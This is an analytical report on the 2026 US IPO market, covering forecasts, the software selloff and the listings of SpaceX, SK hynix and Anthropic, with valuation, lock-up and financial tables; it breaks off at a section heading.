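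In January, Renaissance Capital forecast that 200 to 230 IPOs would raise $40 billion to $60 billion (La Monica, 2026, *Bullish on 2026 IPOs*). The two firms were counting different things. Goldman's forecast of a doubling to 120 implies about 60 IPOs in 2025, but Renaissance counted 202 that year, so Goldman must have left out the small ones. Renaissance must have left the largest ones out of its forecast, because SpaceX alone was considering raising at least $50 billion.

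Bill Smith of Renaissance expected most of the planned technology IPOs to survive the selloff, but forecast a slow period until mid-March. His colleague Matthew Kennedy told CFO Brew that 2026 now looked like "the year of the AI-resistant IPO", with biotech, industrial and consumer companies returning to the market. In IFR, the corporate adviser Rupak Ghose argued that private capital was so plentiful that some of the largest companies might wait until 2027 or later to list, and he doubted that software companies could make up the shortfall.

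The most accurate forecast came from the data firm Crunchbase and included no numerical estimates. At the end of February, Crunchbase found no new IPO filings so far that year from venture-backed software companies worth $1 billion or more. It wrote that if SpaceX listed and software companies stayed away, companies could raise record sums in 2026 through very few IPOs. CryptoRank also published Crunchbase's article as *IPOs Are Holding Up In 2026, But SaaS Debuts Aren’t Happening* (2026).

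### What the $2.9 trillion counted

A figure circulating at the time put the combined value of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $2.9 trillion. It appears to add two valuations that companies hoped for to one at which investors had actually bought shares. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, cited press reports that OpenAI might seek a $1 trillion valuation and that Anthropic's latest funding round had valued it at $380 billion (see also O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX*). Adding the $1.5 trillion that SpaceX was rumored to want gives $2.88 trillion.

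| | Sum behind the $2.9 trillion | Latest valuation at the end of February | PitchBook's estimate for an IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $1.50 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| OpenAI | $1.00 trillion | $0.84 trillion | $1.00 trillion |
| Anthropic | $0.38 trillion | $0.38 trillion | $0.50 trillion |
| Total | $2.88 trillion | $2.47 trillion | $3.00 trillion |

Even the $2.47 trillion is partly uncertain, because SpaceX's $1.25 trillion valuation came from its merger with xAI, another company run by Elon Musk, rather than from selling shares to outsiders. All three totals soon proved too low. SpaceX listed in June at about $1.77 trillion. By then private investors had valued Anthropic at about $965 billion and OpenAI at about $852 billion, according to *Upcoming and Recent IPOs in 2026* (Patel, 2026). Together, the three companies were valued at roughly $3.6 trillion.

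### The lull and the spring reopening

The slow period lasted longer than Smith expected. Few companies list in late February and early March, while they finish their annual accounts, but listings did not pick up afterward. Renaissance Capital (2026) counted 16 IPOs in February and 8 in March.

The software selloff doesn't explain that drop well, since software shares did worse in February than in March, yet February had twice as many IPOs. By March investors also faced the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 1Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026) adds tariffs and trouble among private lenders to the list of causes.

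Kennedy's "AI-resistant" label fit the first quarter well. Investors bought biotech and power equipment companies, and Forgent, which makes electrical equipment, had the only IPO that raised more than $1 billion. But a company can be safe from AI competition and still depend on AI for its sales. Many power equipment makers were growing because AI data centers need so much electricity, so a fall in AI spending would hurt them more than it would hurt most software companies.

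The IPO market recovered quickly in the spring. In one week of May, the total raised in IPOs that year rose from $18 billion to $28 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *Cerebras, SpaceX, and the AI Takeover* (2026). That week's IPOs raised about as much as the first quarter's. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, raised $5.55 billion of that, and its stock rose 68% on its first day.

SpaceX then raised $75 billion in June. The other 47 IPOs of the second quarter raised $29.9 billion, which alone would have been the highest quarterly total since 2021, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 2Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026). PitchBook had predicted in March that there would be little IPO activity before the second half of the year. It was wrong about the market as a whole, but closer to right about the venture-backed companies it was writing about. Apart from a few large exceptions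 such as SpaceX and Cerebras, venture-backed technology companies did not go public.

Liftoff made the notable return among software companies owned by private equity firms. Before Liftoff's June IPO, Renaissance Capital's *Two Storms, the Big Three, and Software's Return* (2026) presented it as a test of whether software companies could list again. Liftoff passed, but it had cut its price range by a quarter, and it earned its money from advertising, not subscriptions.

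Bending Spoons followed around the start of July. The Italian company buys established apps and software businesses, partly with borrowed money, and had about $4.4 billion of debt. Its stock jumped 43%, according to *Q3 2026 IPO Market Opens at Record Pace* (2026). Kennedy called the IPO "a data point for the software industry" but thought the company was very different from most software companies waiting to list. An ordinary subscription software company, the kind investors had feared for in February, would have learned little about its own chances from either IPO.

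### July: from software to AI infrastructure

In the second week of July, the market still looked very receptive to new listings. SK hynix, a South Korean maker of the memory chips that AI systems need in large quantities, raised $26.5 billion in New York at a market value of $1.1 trillion, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* (2026). No foreign company had raised as much in a US listing. The stock rose 12.8% on its first day, and Smith saw this as a signal to AI suppliers worldwide that US markets were "open for business".

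SK hynix's US listing was not strictly an IPO, however, because its shares already traded in Seoul. Its underwriters set the US price slightly above the Korean price and did not have to estimate one from comparable companies.

The next two companies had no such help. Csquare, which runs data centers, sold its shares below its price range and at a steep discount to its rivals, and the stock still fell 2%. Standard Nuclear, a young company that makes nuclear fuel, cut its offering by more than half, and its stock then fell 18%, as Smith (2026) reported.

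Both had listed in the week to 17 July, when investors were selling shares across the AI infrastructure sector, which supplies the chips, data centers and power that AI runs on. Shares in Astera Labs, a chip company, fell 26.5% that week, Cerebras 19.6% and CoreWeave 17.6%. Renaissance's index of recent IPOs fell 8.3%, compared with 1.6% for the S&P 500, and SpaceX shares fell below their offer price for the first time.

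Investors feared that spending on AI had become limitless and circular. Spending is circular when suppliers invest in their own customers, who use the money to buy from them, so that orders overstate real demand. Nvidia and OpenAI, for example, were both customers of and investors in SB Energy, a power company that filed for an IPO on 1 September. SB Energy had a backlog of nearly half a trillion dollars but 2025 revenue of $213 million, according to Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026). It reportedly wanted a valuation of $50 billion, about 235 times that revenue.

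Some of the money leaving AI infrastructure went into the software companies that investors had fled in February. SailPoint gained 14.4% in the same week and Figma 13.5%. This complicates Smith's argument that investors would be better off pricing in the risk of AI before the big IPOs arrived. The February selloff priced in the risk that AI would replace software. It did not prepare investors for the worry that AI spending would not pay off, which had hit CoreWeave in late 2025 and had returned by July.

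Csquare and Standard Nuclear had problems of their own, as Clear Street and AGI did in February. Csquare had grown through acquisitions and had large debts and continuing losses, while its closest rivals paid dividends. Standard Nuclear listed after another nuclear company, X-Energy, had traded poorly, just as AGI had followed PicPay. The war and changes in US interest rate policy also unsettled investors that week, so it is hard to say how much of either failure came from doubts about AI.

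Only eight companies went public in July, compared with an average of 20 over the previous ten years, according to Renaissance Capital's *July IPO Market Update* (2026). SK hynix raised $26.5 billion of the month's $29.3 billion. Consumer companies, which Kennedy had expected to return, also did badly. The sandwich chain Jersey Mike's opened below its offer price, and Oura, which makes smart rings, called off its IPO in September a few hours before pricing. In all, seven companies postponed their IPOs near the end of the third quarter. In October Gravitics, which develops space systems, cut its offering by 60%.

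Jay Ritter, whose statistics on past IPOs are the standard reference, blamed the companies' asking prices. In Chittum (2026), *Is Anthropic the IPO market’s last hope for 2026?*, he said some companies had pulled their IPOs because they would not accept a lower valuation.

### Which companies waited

Ghose was right that private money would let some large companies wait. OpenAI moved its listing to 2027. Databricks, which sells businesses software for storing and analyzing data, raised $5 billion privately in August at a valuation of $190 billion. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, had called 2026 a terrible year to go public. But SpaceX and Anthropic listed even though they had no trouble raising money privately.

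By early March Anthropic and OpenAI had together raised $140 billion from private investors in 2026, according to Benzinga (2026), more than three times what all US IPOs raised in 2025. Companies had been using private capital for years. Joan Farre-Mensa, a finance professor at the University of Illinois Chicago, said in Marketplace's *Why have IPOs gotten so huge?* (2026) that about 100 companies a year now go public, down from about 300 in the 1980s and 1990s. SpaceX was more than 24 years old at its IPO, compared with less than three for Amazon.

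For many other companies, waiting was a sign of weakness. The crypto exchange Kraken stopped work on its IPO in March, and a funding round in April reportedly valued it at about $13.3 billion, down from $20 billion. PitchBook estimated that at least a quarter of "unicorns", private companies whose last funding round valued them at $1 billion or more, were now worth less than that. Of the 17 unicorns that went public in 2025, 14 did so below an earlier private valuation.

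Private investors may not value a company in that position any more highly than public investors do. It can postpone its IPO to avoid a lower price, but unless its business grows quickly, it will face the same choice a year later. Ghose's argument explains why Databricks waited, but Ritter's point about price seems more useful for companies like Kraken.

### The totals for the year

US IPOs had raised $147.6 billion by mid-October, according to Renaissance Capital figures cited by Patel. SpaceX and SK hynix raised $101.5 billion of this. The other 112 companies raised $46.1 billion, slightly more than the $44 billion that 202 companies raised in all of 2025.

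Comparing the same nine months of each year shows a much larger gain in money and a large drop in the number of IPOs.

| | 2025: IPOs | 2025: raised | 2026 without SpaceX and SK hynix: IPOs | 2026 without SpaceX and SK hynix: raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 53 | $8.5 billion | 34 | $9.9 billion |
| Second quarter | 44 | $7.0 billion | 47 | $29.9 billion |
| Third quarter | 64 | $15.3 billion | 29 | $6.3 billion |
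| Total | 161 | $30.8 billion | 110 | $46.1 billion |

Excluding SpaceX and SK hynix, IPOs raised 50% more than in the first nine months of 2025, but there were 32% fewer of them. They raised an average of $419 million, compared with $191 million in 2025. So the year was good for companies large enough to sell several hundred million dollars of stock, particularly those that supplied AI developers, and poor for most others.

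Nearly two thirds of the $46.1 billion came in the second quarter. Autumn was especially weak. On 8 September Renaissance put the year's total so far at $146 billion and expected "a steady stream of deals", but over the next five weeks IPOs added less than $2 billion.

Anthropic's IPO in November raised $81.3 billion. Adding that to the mid-October total gives about $229 billion, not counting other offerings since then. SpaceX, SK hynix and Anthropic account for 80% of that sum.

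Dealogic's count, which Reuters published after Anthropic's first day of trading on 19 November, is a little lower. Nasdaq had 64 IPOs that raised $201.8 billion and the New York Stock Exchange had 42 that raised $20.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq’s 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026), for a total of 106 IPOs and $222.6 billion. The 103 IPOs outside the three largest raised about $40 billion, or about $29 billion if Dealogic included the overallotment shares that SpaceX sold.

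Goldman's $160 billion forecast was therefore too low, even though OpenAI never listed. In March PitchBook expected SpaceX to raise $50 billion to $75 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic another $50 billion between them. If Goldman assumed similar amounts, it was expecting $35 billion to $60 billion from all other companies, which is about what they raised. Its forecast fell short because Anthropic alone raised far more than PitchBook had expected from Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

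Renaissance's January forecast was also roughly right about the amount raised, if it excluded the giants, but far too high on the number of companies. In September, Renaissance still expected 200 IPOs for the year. Companies had completed 114 by mid-October, so reaching 200 would have required 86 more in eleven weeks.

### Did the giants take money from smaller companies?

PitchBook warned in March that IPOs by SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb money that would otherwise go to smaller technology IPOs. Together, the three companies were likely to raise about as much as all venture-backed companies had raised in US IPOs over the previous decade.

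Fund managers keep little cash, so a manager who buys a large new stock must sell something else or buy less of the next one. A fund that has $200 million set aside for IPOs and spends $150 million on SpaceX has $50 million left for the season's other IPOs, unless it sells existing holdings. Fund managers and bankers also have limited time, so a manager who spends a week studying SpaceX may not look at a $300 million software company.

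Tunguz described another route, through index funds, which hold every stock in an index in proportion to its size. To buy shares in a very large newly listed company, these funds have to sell other shares, mostly in the largest companies. Funds that follow price trends may then sell those shares too. This should hurt Nvidia more than a small company on its roadshow, but a fall in large technology stocks would lower the valuations underwriters use to price IPOs.

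The best evidence that giant IPOs crowd out smaller ones comes from people who arrange IPOs. Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, said in November that some smaller companies were moving their offerings to early 2027 to give investors time to absorb Anthropic's (EconoTimes, 2026; see also Dobler, 2026, *Bank-of-America-Chef*). Moynihan is in a position to know because his bank arranges share sales, but a company that postpones may find it easier to blame Anthropic than weak demand for its own stock. In late August Smith also warned that a scheduled giant IPO could hold back others, as Renaissance had said of SpaceX. The collapse in smaller IPOs after June fits this account.

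The timing fits less well. Smaller companies raised the most money in the same quarter as SpaceX. They raised far less in the third quarter, when SK hynix raised only about a third as much as SpaceX had. The number of IPOs was already down 36% in the first quarter, before any of the giants sold shares.

Companies may have hurried to list before SpaceX, which would have raised the second-quarter total at the expense of the third. Seven IPOs were scheduled for the week in which SpaceX was preparing to start its roadshow, making it one of the busiest weeks since 2021. Adding the two quarters together removes this effect. Companies other than SpaceX and SK hynix raised $36.2 billion over those six months, 62% more than the $22.3 billion raised by all IPOs a year earlier. Tariffs made the spring of 2025 a weak comparison, but the increase suggests that neither giant took much money away from other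 IPOs.

Investors also had far more money than the giant offerings required. The 50 largest public companies were worth about $41 trillion in March, according to Benzinga. SpaceX, SK hynix and Anthropic together raised less than 0.5% of that. Funds that specialize in new stocks have much less to spend and may have run short, but general funds could have bought the new stocks if they had liked the prices.

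Other causes explain much of the third-quarter drop, including the fall in AI infrastructure shares, the war, and owners who wanted too high a price for their companies. Before the midterm elections in November, an adviser at the accounting firm PwC said that some companies that might list in 2027 were even asking whether they could do so in 2026, according to ION Analytics (2026).

This evidence suggests that giant IPOs affected the timing of smaller companies' listings more than the amount those companies could raise. Moynihan said the postponed offerings were still viable. If he is right, they should appear in early 2027. If many don't, there will be a stronger case that Anthropic took money investors would otherwise have put into them.

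Kennedy argued in October that a successful giant IPO would help other IPOs, because investors who profit from one put the money into the next. The effect depends on those profits lasting. SpaceX rose 19% on its first day but was below its offer price within about five weeks, so investors who had kept their shares had no gains to reinvest when Csquare and Standard Nuclear went public.

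## SpaceX: a $75 billion listing in June and the fall that followed

SpaceX listed four months after the software selloff. It launched rockets and sold satellite internet, but most of its capital spending went into AI, through a business it had acquired on 2 February, the day before Anthropic's plug-ins caused software shares to fall sharply.

### Rockets, Starlink and xAI

That business was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models. It had acquired X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX paid for xAI entirely in stock, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Musk controlled all three companies, so the accounts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) combine their results for earlier years too. The 2025 figures therefore include AI losses from before SpaceX owned xAI. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) breaks those figures down by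 business.

| 2025 | Revenue | Adjusted Ebitda | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (launches) | $4.09 billion | $0.65 billion | $3.83 billion |
| Connectivity (Starlink) | $11.39 billion | $7.17 billion | $4.18 billion |
| AI (xAI and X) | $3.20 billion | −$1.24 billion | $12.73 billion |
| Total | $18.67 billion | $6.58 billion | $20.74 billion |

The launch business and Starlink, the satellite internet service, roughly covered their own investment, together earning $7.8 billion and investing $8.0 billion. Starlink alone earned about $3 billion more than it invested, and Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* describes it as effectively subsidizing xAI. But the AI business used up $14 billion, and most of the difference had to come from cash reserves, lenders and shareholders.

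SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025, after a profit of $791 million in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it lost another $4.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $528 million a year earlier. In those three months it invested $10.1 billion, including $7.7 billion in AI. Its cash fell from $24.8 billion to $15.9 billion, and it owed $29.1 billion. Without new money, it could not have kept spending at that rate until the end of the year.

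### Which AI risks applied

The fear in February that customers or small rivals could build a substitute with AI did not apply to SpaceX. According to the company profile from Smith's firm, Renaissance Capital, SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023 and has about 9,600 working satellites. A competitor would need rockets, factories and radio spectrum, and cheaper code would not make any of these much easier to get.

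SpaceX hoped to profit from what February's sellers had feared. Its prospectus describes Macrohard, a platform under development that is meant to create "a fully AI-operated software company". Within days of listing, SpaceX set out to buy Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, with $60 billion of new stock, according to Morningstar.

SpaceX was exposed instead to the worry that had hurt CoreWeave in late 2025, that AI spending would not pay off. Its AI business, including X, took in only $818 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), about a ninth of what SpaceX invested in AI that quarter. Grok competed with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

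The boldest part of the plan was to run AI data centers in orbit, on satellites that would use solar power and shed their heat into space. SpaceX expected to start deploying them "as early as 2028". It also expected Starship, its largest rocket, to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, so Starship had not yet done this at the time of the IPO. Investors who wanted only the launch business and Starlink had to invest in these plans too.

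### The offering

SpaceX filed confidentially on 1 April, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and published its registration statement on 20 May. It began its roadshow on 4 June, the earliest date the SEC's 15-day rule allowed.

SpaceX named a single expected price of $135 a share for 555,555,555 new shares, instead of a price range. A range lets underwriters find out how demand changes with the price, so SpaceX gave up some of that information. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), written for European buyers, set a maximum of $162, which left room to raise the price.

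On 11 June, SpaceX confirmed its price of $135 a share, which raised $75 billion and valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. The previous record was $25.6 billion, set by the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2019, as GovConWire noted. The underwriters bought all 83.3 million overallotment shares, bringing the total sold to 638.9 million. According to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), the company received about $85.7 billion. Buyers paid $86.25 billion, and the underwriters' fee probably explains the difference. If so, the banks earned only about 0.7% on the original $75 billion.

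The $135 share price valued SpaceX at 95 times its 2025 revenue. Investors also got very little say in the company, because Musk kept about 82.4% of the votes, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each.

### Who could buy, and who had to

Unlike most companies going public, SpaceX offered shares at the IPO price to the public in the US, Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and Switzerland. It set aside up to 55.6 million shares, a tenth of the original offering, for small investors in seven other European countries, including Germany, France and Spain. It also reserved up to 5% of the offering, worth $3.75 billion, for certain employees and people its executives named.

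Index funds must buy any stock that joins their index, but many indexes count only the shares that are free to trade. At first, those shares made up $86 billion of SpaceX's $1.77 trillion value, so funds tracking these indexes needed relatively little stock. They must buy more as insiders' shares become free to trade.

By early December, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds of all kinds held about 580 million shares, or 4.3% of the company, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*, a market data page. Funds were not obliged to buy all of these shares. Morningstar credited SpaceX for a record quarter at technology funds, whose customers had chosen to invest.

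### The share price from June to December

Trading began on Friday 12 June. CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO* reported a first trade at $150, and the stock closed at $160.95. The first-day return of 19% was close to the 21% average for recent US IPOs priced within their range, but the money left on the table came to $16.6 billion, more than for all the US IPOs of 2025 combined.

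The shares rose for two more days and touched $225.64 on 16 June. On 22 June they fell 16.4%. The next morning they briefly traded at $147.11, below the price of their first trade, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market* (Combs, 2026). They first dipped below the offer price on 15 July but recovered by the close.

| Date in 2026 | Close | Return from offer | Change from the $225.64 peak | Change from the highest close |
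|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | $160.95 | +19% | – | – |
| 16 June | $201.80 | +49% | −11% | 0% |
| 23 June | $156.11 | +16% | −31% | −23% |
| 15 July | $135.27 | 0% | −40% | −33% |
| 31 July | $108.37 | −20% | −52% | −46% |
| 4 August | $125.33 | −7% | −44% | −38% |
| 31 August | $143.69 | +6% | −36% | −29% |
| 30 September | $150.86 | +12% | −33% | −25% |
| 30 October | $134.72 | 0% | −40% | −33% |
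| 4 December | $132.01 | −2% | −41% | −35% |

The June closes come from the daily table in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*, and the month-end figures for July to September from Digrin's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)*.

Press reports put the fall from the peak at between 30% and more than 50%, and each figure was right at some point. The stock was 31% below its peak on 23 June and 52% below on 31 July. It was still 52% below on 6 August, when De Palmas (2026), in *SpaceX Stock Near All-Time Low as Investors Gauge Starlink’s Funding Power*, reported a price of about $108. But Holloway (2026), in *SpaceX IPO Share Price Slumps Over 50% From Its Peak*, still gave the fall as more than 50% on 4 September, when the stock had recovered to about 36% below its peak.

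In July, Quartz (2026) reported a 43% fall from a record close of $211.39, but the daily table has no close above $201.80. From $201.80, the fall would have been about 40%.

On 20 November the shares fell 5% to $131.16 in morning trading. *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price* (Moadel, 2026) linked the fall to reports about SpaceX's lenders. The stock had already spent late July and early August well below its $135 IPO price, and had closed 28 cents below it on 30 October. By 27 November it was at $127.44, according to *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (EconoTimes, 2026).

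By 4 December, investors who bought in the IPO and held on had lost just over 2%, while those who bought at the first day's closing price had lost 18%. The company's market value, about $1.79 trillion, was slightly higher than at the IPO because it had issued more shares since.

### Was the price too high?

Axios argued against the valuation before the shares went on sale. In 2025, 200 companies in the S&P 500 had more revenue than SpaceX, and Tesla had five times as much. The IPO price depended on future growth and on investors' faith in Musk. Fortune (2026) reported that by August, investors worried that Musk had oversold the company's prospects.

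SpaceX has reported strong results since then. Third-quarter revenue rose 161% from a year earlier to $14.58 billion, and the company made a profit of $4.4 billion. Revenue from AI products and computing infrastructure rose more than ninefold to $7.6 billion, over half the total. The company forecast revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027.

After six months, SpaceX trades within a few percent of its offer price, which is weak evidence that the offer price was wrong. The mid-June price is much harder to defend. At $225.64 a share, SpaceX was worth nearly $3 trillion, and nothing it had published since the IPO justified a two-thirds rise in three trading days. Analysts' 12-month price targets still range from $70 to $800.

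### Few shares, then many

As with Figma, the small float (the number of shares available to trade) helps explain both the jump and the fall. SpaceX had sold less than 5% of its stock. On the first day, investors traded 522 million shares, more than four fifths of the number sold in the IPO. On 22 June, trades in 169 million shares, little more than 1% of the company, cut its market value by about $400 billion.

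Investors also knew that more shares could be sold as SpaceX's lock-up ended in stages, as Quartz reported. Insiders could sell 20% of their restricted shares after the first earnings report, then another 7% on each of five dates between 70 and 135 days after the offering. A further 10% would have become available early if the stock had reached $175.50, 30% above the offer price, and stayed there, according to Gadget Review's *SpaceX Stock Is Down 16.4%* and FXStreet (2026).

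The first release, on 6 August, covered up to 911.5 million shares, when about 640 million were already trading. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky said in Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* (2026) that many employees and early investors had pledged their stock to buy houses and other things and needed to sell. Jay Ritter expected "a little bit of a further dip".

By 20 July short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back for less, had bet against nearly a third of SpaceX's float. Musk replied on X that the "survival probability" of firms that kept up such bets was "very low". By 27 July the stock had fallen in 13 of 16 sessions, according to Quartz (2026).

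The stock rose by almost 40% between 6 August and 30 September, even though roughly 1.9 billion shares became available to sell in that period, according to the published lock-up schedule. That was nearly three times as many as SpaceX had sold in June. Fear of the releases may well have pushed the stock down in July, but the releases themselves evidently did not keep it down. Short sellers probably helped raise the price, because they have to buy shares to close their positions. Ritter had pointed out that some might do so once the lock-up ended, and that insiders would not sell everything they could.

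SpaceX's share price recovered faster than Facebook's, the best-known precedent. After the June listing and the fall that followed, it was back above the offer price by the end of August. Facebook fell from its offer price of $38 to below $20 within months of its 2012 IPO and took more than 14 months to get back above $38 (Miami Herald, 2026).

### The AI bill

The fall on 5 August is the best evidence that AI spending hurt the stock. The evening before, SpaceX had reported second-quarter revenue of $7.81 billion, up 92% and well above the $6.93 billion that analysts expected (Hyerczyk, 2026, *SpaceX Stock Slides as Lock-Up Expiry Overshadows 92% Revenue Beat*). Its net loss had narrowed to $541 million. But quarterly spending had risen sixfold, and the shares dropped 13.6%, according to SentiSense's *SpaceX Shares Plunge 13.6% on AI Capex Surge and Lockup*. The wider market cannot have been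 the cause, since the S&P 500 set a record that day (Evans, 2026, *SpaceX left behind as US stocks rally*). However, investors were also worried about the first lock-up release, which was a day away.

In October SpaceX raised its spending plans again, forecasting capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter, nearly twice what it had spent in all of 2025. Two such quarters would use up most of the money from the IPO. This time investors approved, and the stock rose 6.6% in after-hours trading on 20 October, because the AI business now had revenue to go with its costs.

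SpaceX's finance chief said that new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices for computing power. Those prices should eventually fall, because returns that high encourage other companies to build data centers, which adds supply. SpaceX would still have to pay for the equipment it had ordered.

A deal announced on 26 October is an example of that risk. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop* (2026) reports that SpaceX committed to a lease of about $40 billion for AI chips and related equipment, with deliveries in the first half of 2027. Another company buys the Nvidia chips, and SpaceX makes quarterly payments for five years to use them. Morales's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (2026) calls it a "hell-or-high-water" lease, meaning SpaceX must pay whatever happens.

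The chips are the lenders' collateral, which they would want to seize and sell if SpaceX stopped paying. They couldn't do that if the chips were in orbit. On 20 November Moadel cited a Financial Times report that lenders had tried to stop Musk from launching the chips into space. It was unclear whether the final agreement included such a ban. The concern was plausible because the lease would run into 2032 and SpaceX hoped to start building data centers in orbit in 2028. Buyers of the largest portion of the bonds also demanded an unusually high yield.

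The risk that the chips would be out of reach was a strange reason for shareholders to sell, because the lenders would bear the loss. The morning's fall also took more than $90 billion off SpaceX's market value, over twice the size of the whole financing. Shareholders had better reason to worry about the yield, which suggested that lenders saw a real chance of default and that future borrowing would be expensive.

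### SpaceX and the rest of the market

From July onward, SpaceX often fell together with other companies that depend on AI spending. It first dipped below $135 in the same week that AI infrastructure shares fell. In October, when the stock lost 10.7%, hedge fund clients of Goldman Sachs were selling AI shares heavily, although EconoTimes noted that none of the reports tied this to SpaceX. On 20 November the Nasdaq 100 index was down only 1%, so most of that morning's loss was specific to SpaceX. On 4 December, by contrast, SpaceX lost 4.9% in a wider fall in which Nvidia and Broadcom each lost 7.8% and Oracle lost 9.4%.

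Kedrosky thought the IPO might itself have turned investors against AI stocks, because they sold that year's biggest gainers, particularly chip makers, to pay for SpaceX shares. Some investors must have done this, but buyers paid for their IPO shares on 15 June, and AI infrastructure shares didn't fall sharply until a month later, when investors were also selling SpaceX. Doubts about AI spending explain both falls. If Kedrosky is right, the same should happen whenever a company of this size sells a small part of its stock, and Kedrosky expected it to happen with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

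## Anthropic: the largest IPO on record, sold during a second fall in AI shares

Anthropic's plug-ins had set off the worst of the selling in February. When the company went public on 19 November, investors were selling AI companies' shares. Anthropic still priced its stock above the range and raised more than SpaceX had in June, but the stock closed below the offer price on its fourth day of trading.

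### From the May funding round to the roadshow

In late May private investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. The round made Anthropic more valuable than OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC.

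The listing then slipped from October to November. On 14 October Anthropic told prospective investors that its third-quarter revenue had grown 45% from the previous quarter, to $16.8 billion. Some were disappointed because revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $102b in first half of 2026* (2026), a Reuters story whose headline gives the loss in Singapore dollars. Investors who had discussed a valuation of $2 trillion began to discuss $1.5 trillion.

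Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October without a price, a number of shares or third-quarter accounts. Some critics accused it of hiding a weak quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this was unfair because 26 days was too little time to prepare full accounts to prospectus standard. The accounts followed on 2 November. The roadshow began on 10 November, 15 days after the public filing, the earliest date the SEC's rule allowed.

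### Fast growth and a $104 billion loss

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Operating loss | 8.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Accounting charge on convertible notes | 34 | 72 | 22 | 94 |
| Net loss | 42 | 80.7 | 23.3 | 104 |

The nine-month loss and charge come from the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The third-quarter charge and the first-half operating loss are differences between published totals.

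The accounting charge made up about nine tenths of the $104 billion loss. It came from convertible notes, loans the lender can exchange for shares. For example, a company might borrow $1 billion and let its lenders swap the loan for 10 million shares, worth $100 each at the time. If the share price rises to $500, the lenders can claim $5 billion of stock. A company that reports such notes at their current value must then show a $5 billion debt and a $4 billion loss, although it has paid out no money. The debt disappears once the lenders swap the notes for shares.

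Anthropic reported an enormous loss because its valuation had risen so fast. The reverse happened at Liftoff, where a fall in the share price added to third-quarter profit. Anthropic's existing shareholders do lose out, because the noteholders get their shares for far less than they are now worth, but the company does not have to pay $94 billion in cash.

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) is only partly right to call this a one-off charge, because Anthropic took a similar charge in 2025 and another in the third quarter. It would keep taking them as long as its valuation rose and the notes remained outstanding.

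The operating results are a better guide to the business. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.1 billion in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it made $974 million, its only operating profit in seven quarters, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives two main reasons for that loss. Anthropic bought computing power on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and it recorded $2 billion of non-cash costs for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation-matching costs and share-based pay, its profit would have been about 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two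 quarters.

Mowshowitz considers Anthropic profitable. It took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, and it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised. These figures are a fair response to alarm about the headline loss, but they are little guide to future bills. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and data centers. It owes $69.8 billion of that by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.

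The $69.8 billion is nearly twice what Anthropic would spend in a year on computing and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the IPO and a private share sale brought in another $117.6 billion before fees. Together, these sums cover less than 60% of the commitments due by 2030, so revenue from customers will have to cover the rest. Anthropic has some room to reduce its commitments, because about $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions that have not yet been met or can be cancelled before the agreements take effect, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

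### The fall in AI shares

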